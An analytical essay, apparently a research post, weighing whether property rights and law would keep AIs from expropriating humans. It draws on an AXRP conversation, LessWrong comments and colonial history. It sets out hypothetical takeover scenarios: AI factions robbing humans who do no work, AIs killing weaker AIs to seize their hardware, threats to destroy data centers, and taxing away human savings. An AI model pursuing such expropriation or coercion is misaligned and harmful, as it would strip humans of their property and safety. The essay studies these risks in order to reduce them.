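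On AXRP, Assadi responds to comparisons between humans and animals by arguing that people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan suggests that AIs may one day cooperate in ways humans can't grasp, and so see humans as people see ants. Assadi replies that the ice cream seller may never understand how Amazon works but can still own a cart. Filan thinks this shows that few advances in cooperation would shut humans out, but he isn't convinced that none would.

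Filan also points out that people kill pigs, which clearly don't want to die, without worrying that this sets a bad example for AIs. Assadi replies that pigs themselves don't follow any rule against killing. He adds that most people have never thought about how a more capable species might judge them, whereas AIs would know that better AIs were coming. He concedes that the argument might be a reason for him to become a vegetarian again.

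### Owners who are no longer useful

AIs might also respect the property only of owners who contribute something. Filan raises this as his main objection, since humans who live on investments would be the obvious group to exclude. Assadi asks him to imagine three types of AI, with type A the weakest and type C the best. Type A may still have a job when the question of robbing humans comes up, but newer AIs will eventually replace it, and then it will live on its savings too. It therefore has a good reason to oppose a rule that allows robbing those who don't work.

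Filan then supposes that the best AIs do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate, because the weaker AIs that do the other 40% might go on strike or demand higher pay. Filan points out that the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do. Assadi answers that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centers. Small models might also always be better suited to simple, repetitive jobs, so conquerors who killed them would have to build new ones.

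Individual AIs with their own savings have more reason to fear obsolescence than factions do. A faction that replaces its old models can pass their property on to the new ones, so it needn't care what happens to idle owners in general. The faction as a whole may still fear falling behind its rivals. It would then want a rule against robbing the weak, which it would not want if it expected to stay ahead.

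### What colonial history supports

A comment in the LessWrong thread *Why Not Wait on AI Risk* tests Hanson's argument against colonial history. European powers fought each other constantly, but they managed to divide up much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American who expects the laws that keep peace among Europeans to protect his people too, and says he would have been "disastrously wrong." (Filan associates this kind of comparison with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.)

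Rivals can agree on whose property claims count even while they are at war. A commenter on Ruthenis's post objected that colonizers mostly fought each other, but the European empires still agreed to divide up the right to buy Native land. Under *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, American courts protected settlers' deeds but not private purchases from Native sellers. Settlers kept buying land and building farms, apparently without fearing that their own property would be taken next. This is hard to reconcile with the view that robbing one group alarms every other owner.

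Assadi replies that conquerors have seldom taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. He also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to collect taxes instead.

In both cases, though, the conquered were useful to their conquerors. Assadi says that the Spanish made the Aztec royal family into nobles because this made Mexico easier to run, and the Chinese paid taxes because they went on farming. Humans who lived on dividends would do no work for the AIs, and the AIs might not need their help to govern anyone. These examples support Salib and Goldstein's argument, in which the weak have something to sell, better than Assadi's.

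Assadi accepts that the United States took much more from Native Americans than most conquerors took from the people they conquered, but he doubts that this was in its own interest. By his account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Native nations to adopt modern farming, so that they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. The Cherokees adopted both modern farming and a system of government similar to the American one. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and Andrew Jackson's administration forced them to move to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi thinks this was a mistake that hurt the United States, because other nations learned not to trust it and fought harder.

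The treaty and battle counts in the last section fit his account, since the shift toward battles came soon after the removals, but the new standing army could explain that shift equally well. Jefferson's policy was also harsher than it sounds. Assadi calls it a "semi-coerced sale", and Jefferson was president in 1804 when William Henry Harrison played the Delaware and the Piankashaw against each other. The owners would have lost nine tenths of their land even under the version that Assadi considers rational.

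The Cherokees had treaties, farms and a government that Americans could deal with, but they still lost their land. If Assadi is right that removing them was irrational, humans would have to rely on AIs not to make similar mistakes. Filan worries about a chain reaction in which one robbery makes the next more likely. He suggests each AI might have a 0.5% chance of starting such a chain reaction. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 39%. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks AIs might police each other to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers.

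Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited those who carried it out. British colonists killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians in the early 19th century and sent the few survivors to a penal colony. Assadi attributes this to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of both a shared legal system and any Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He notes that some of the claims about how little technology the Tasmanians had are disputed. Filan observes that the gap between AIs and humans would eventually be just as large. Assadi answers that by then the two would have lived under the same property law for a long time. The Cherokees' experience makes this less reassuring, although they had treaties with the American government rather than a full place in its legal system.

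### Whether mixed ownership would blur the line

Much therefore depends on how easily AIs could settle on a rule that protected only their own property. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs would be dangerous because every faction could see which side the others would take, so they could turn on humans without first plotting in secret. Robbing humans would also set less of a precedent for AIs robbing each other, because AIs could treat humans as a special case if no other division were as clear. The post therefore favors a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, with trade and friendship between them, and warns against separate laws for humans and robots. Current law already separates humans from AIs, since it lets humans own property and treats AIs as property.

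Hanson likewise wants the distinction between "them" and "us" to matter less than other distinctions. Mixed ownership might help. Suppose humans own a power plant worth 100 and owe faction B 60 on it. If faction A occupies the plant and keeps everything, B loses 60, so B has a reason to defend the human owners. But if A kept repaying the loan and took only the humans' 40, B would lose nothing.

Mixed ownership depends on records of who owns what, and those records would also make it possible to carry out an order canceling every share in a human's name. Mixed ownership is therefore a better defense against military attack than against such an order. It would work better if the human part were hard to separate. For example, AIs might own funds that owned companies that humans partly owned, or many AIs might depend on income from human customers, which they would lose if those customers lost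 their money.

Divisions among AIs could matter as much as the one between AIs and humans. Factions might differ so much that each saw the others as outsiders, and some might do more business with humans than with other AIs. But Europeans of different nations and religions fought each other for centuries and still treated Native claims to land as different from their own. Humans would also be easy to single out by their bodies and their slowness. A rule protecting only AIs' property seems fairly easy for AIs to come up with, so humans would be safer relying on AIs that would lose from such a rule than on AIs not thinking of it.

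### Losing wealth without theft

Humans could also lose most of what they own without anyone breaking the law. Foreign companies can't vote in the countries where they do business, but Salib and Goldstein point out that few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would end the gains from dealing with them. Humans who owned property but did no work would offer no such gains. An AI-run government that no longer needed human workers could tax away human savings or print enough money to make them worthless.

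Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some owners to lose their property in them. On AXRP, he guesses that the risk of something like extinction or enslavement is roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk in his estimate comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated group of them, overtaking the rest of the economy very quickly.

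A commenter on Hanson's post describes a future in which 100 trillion AIs share the planet with 10 billion humans. Oxygen corrodes metal and feeds fires, so the AIs vote to remove it from the atmosphere. They subsidize the people already alive, but anyone born later has to buy oxygen at the market price and pay for any damage from leaks.
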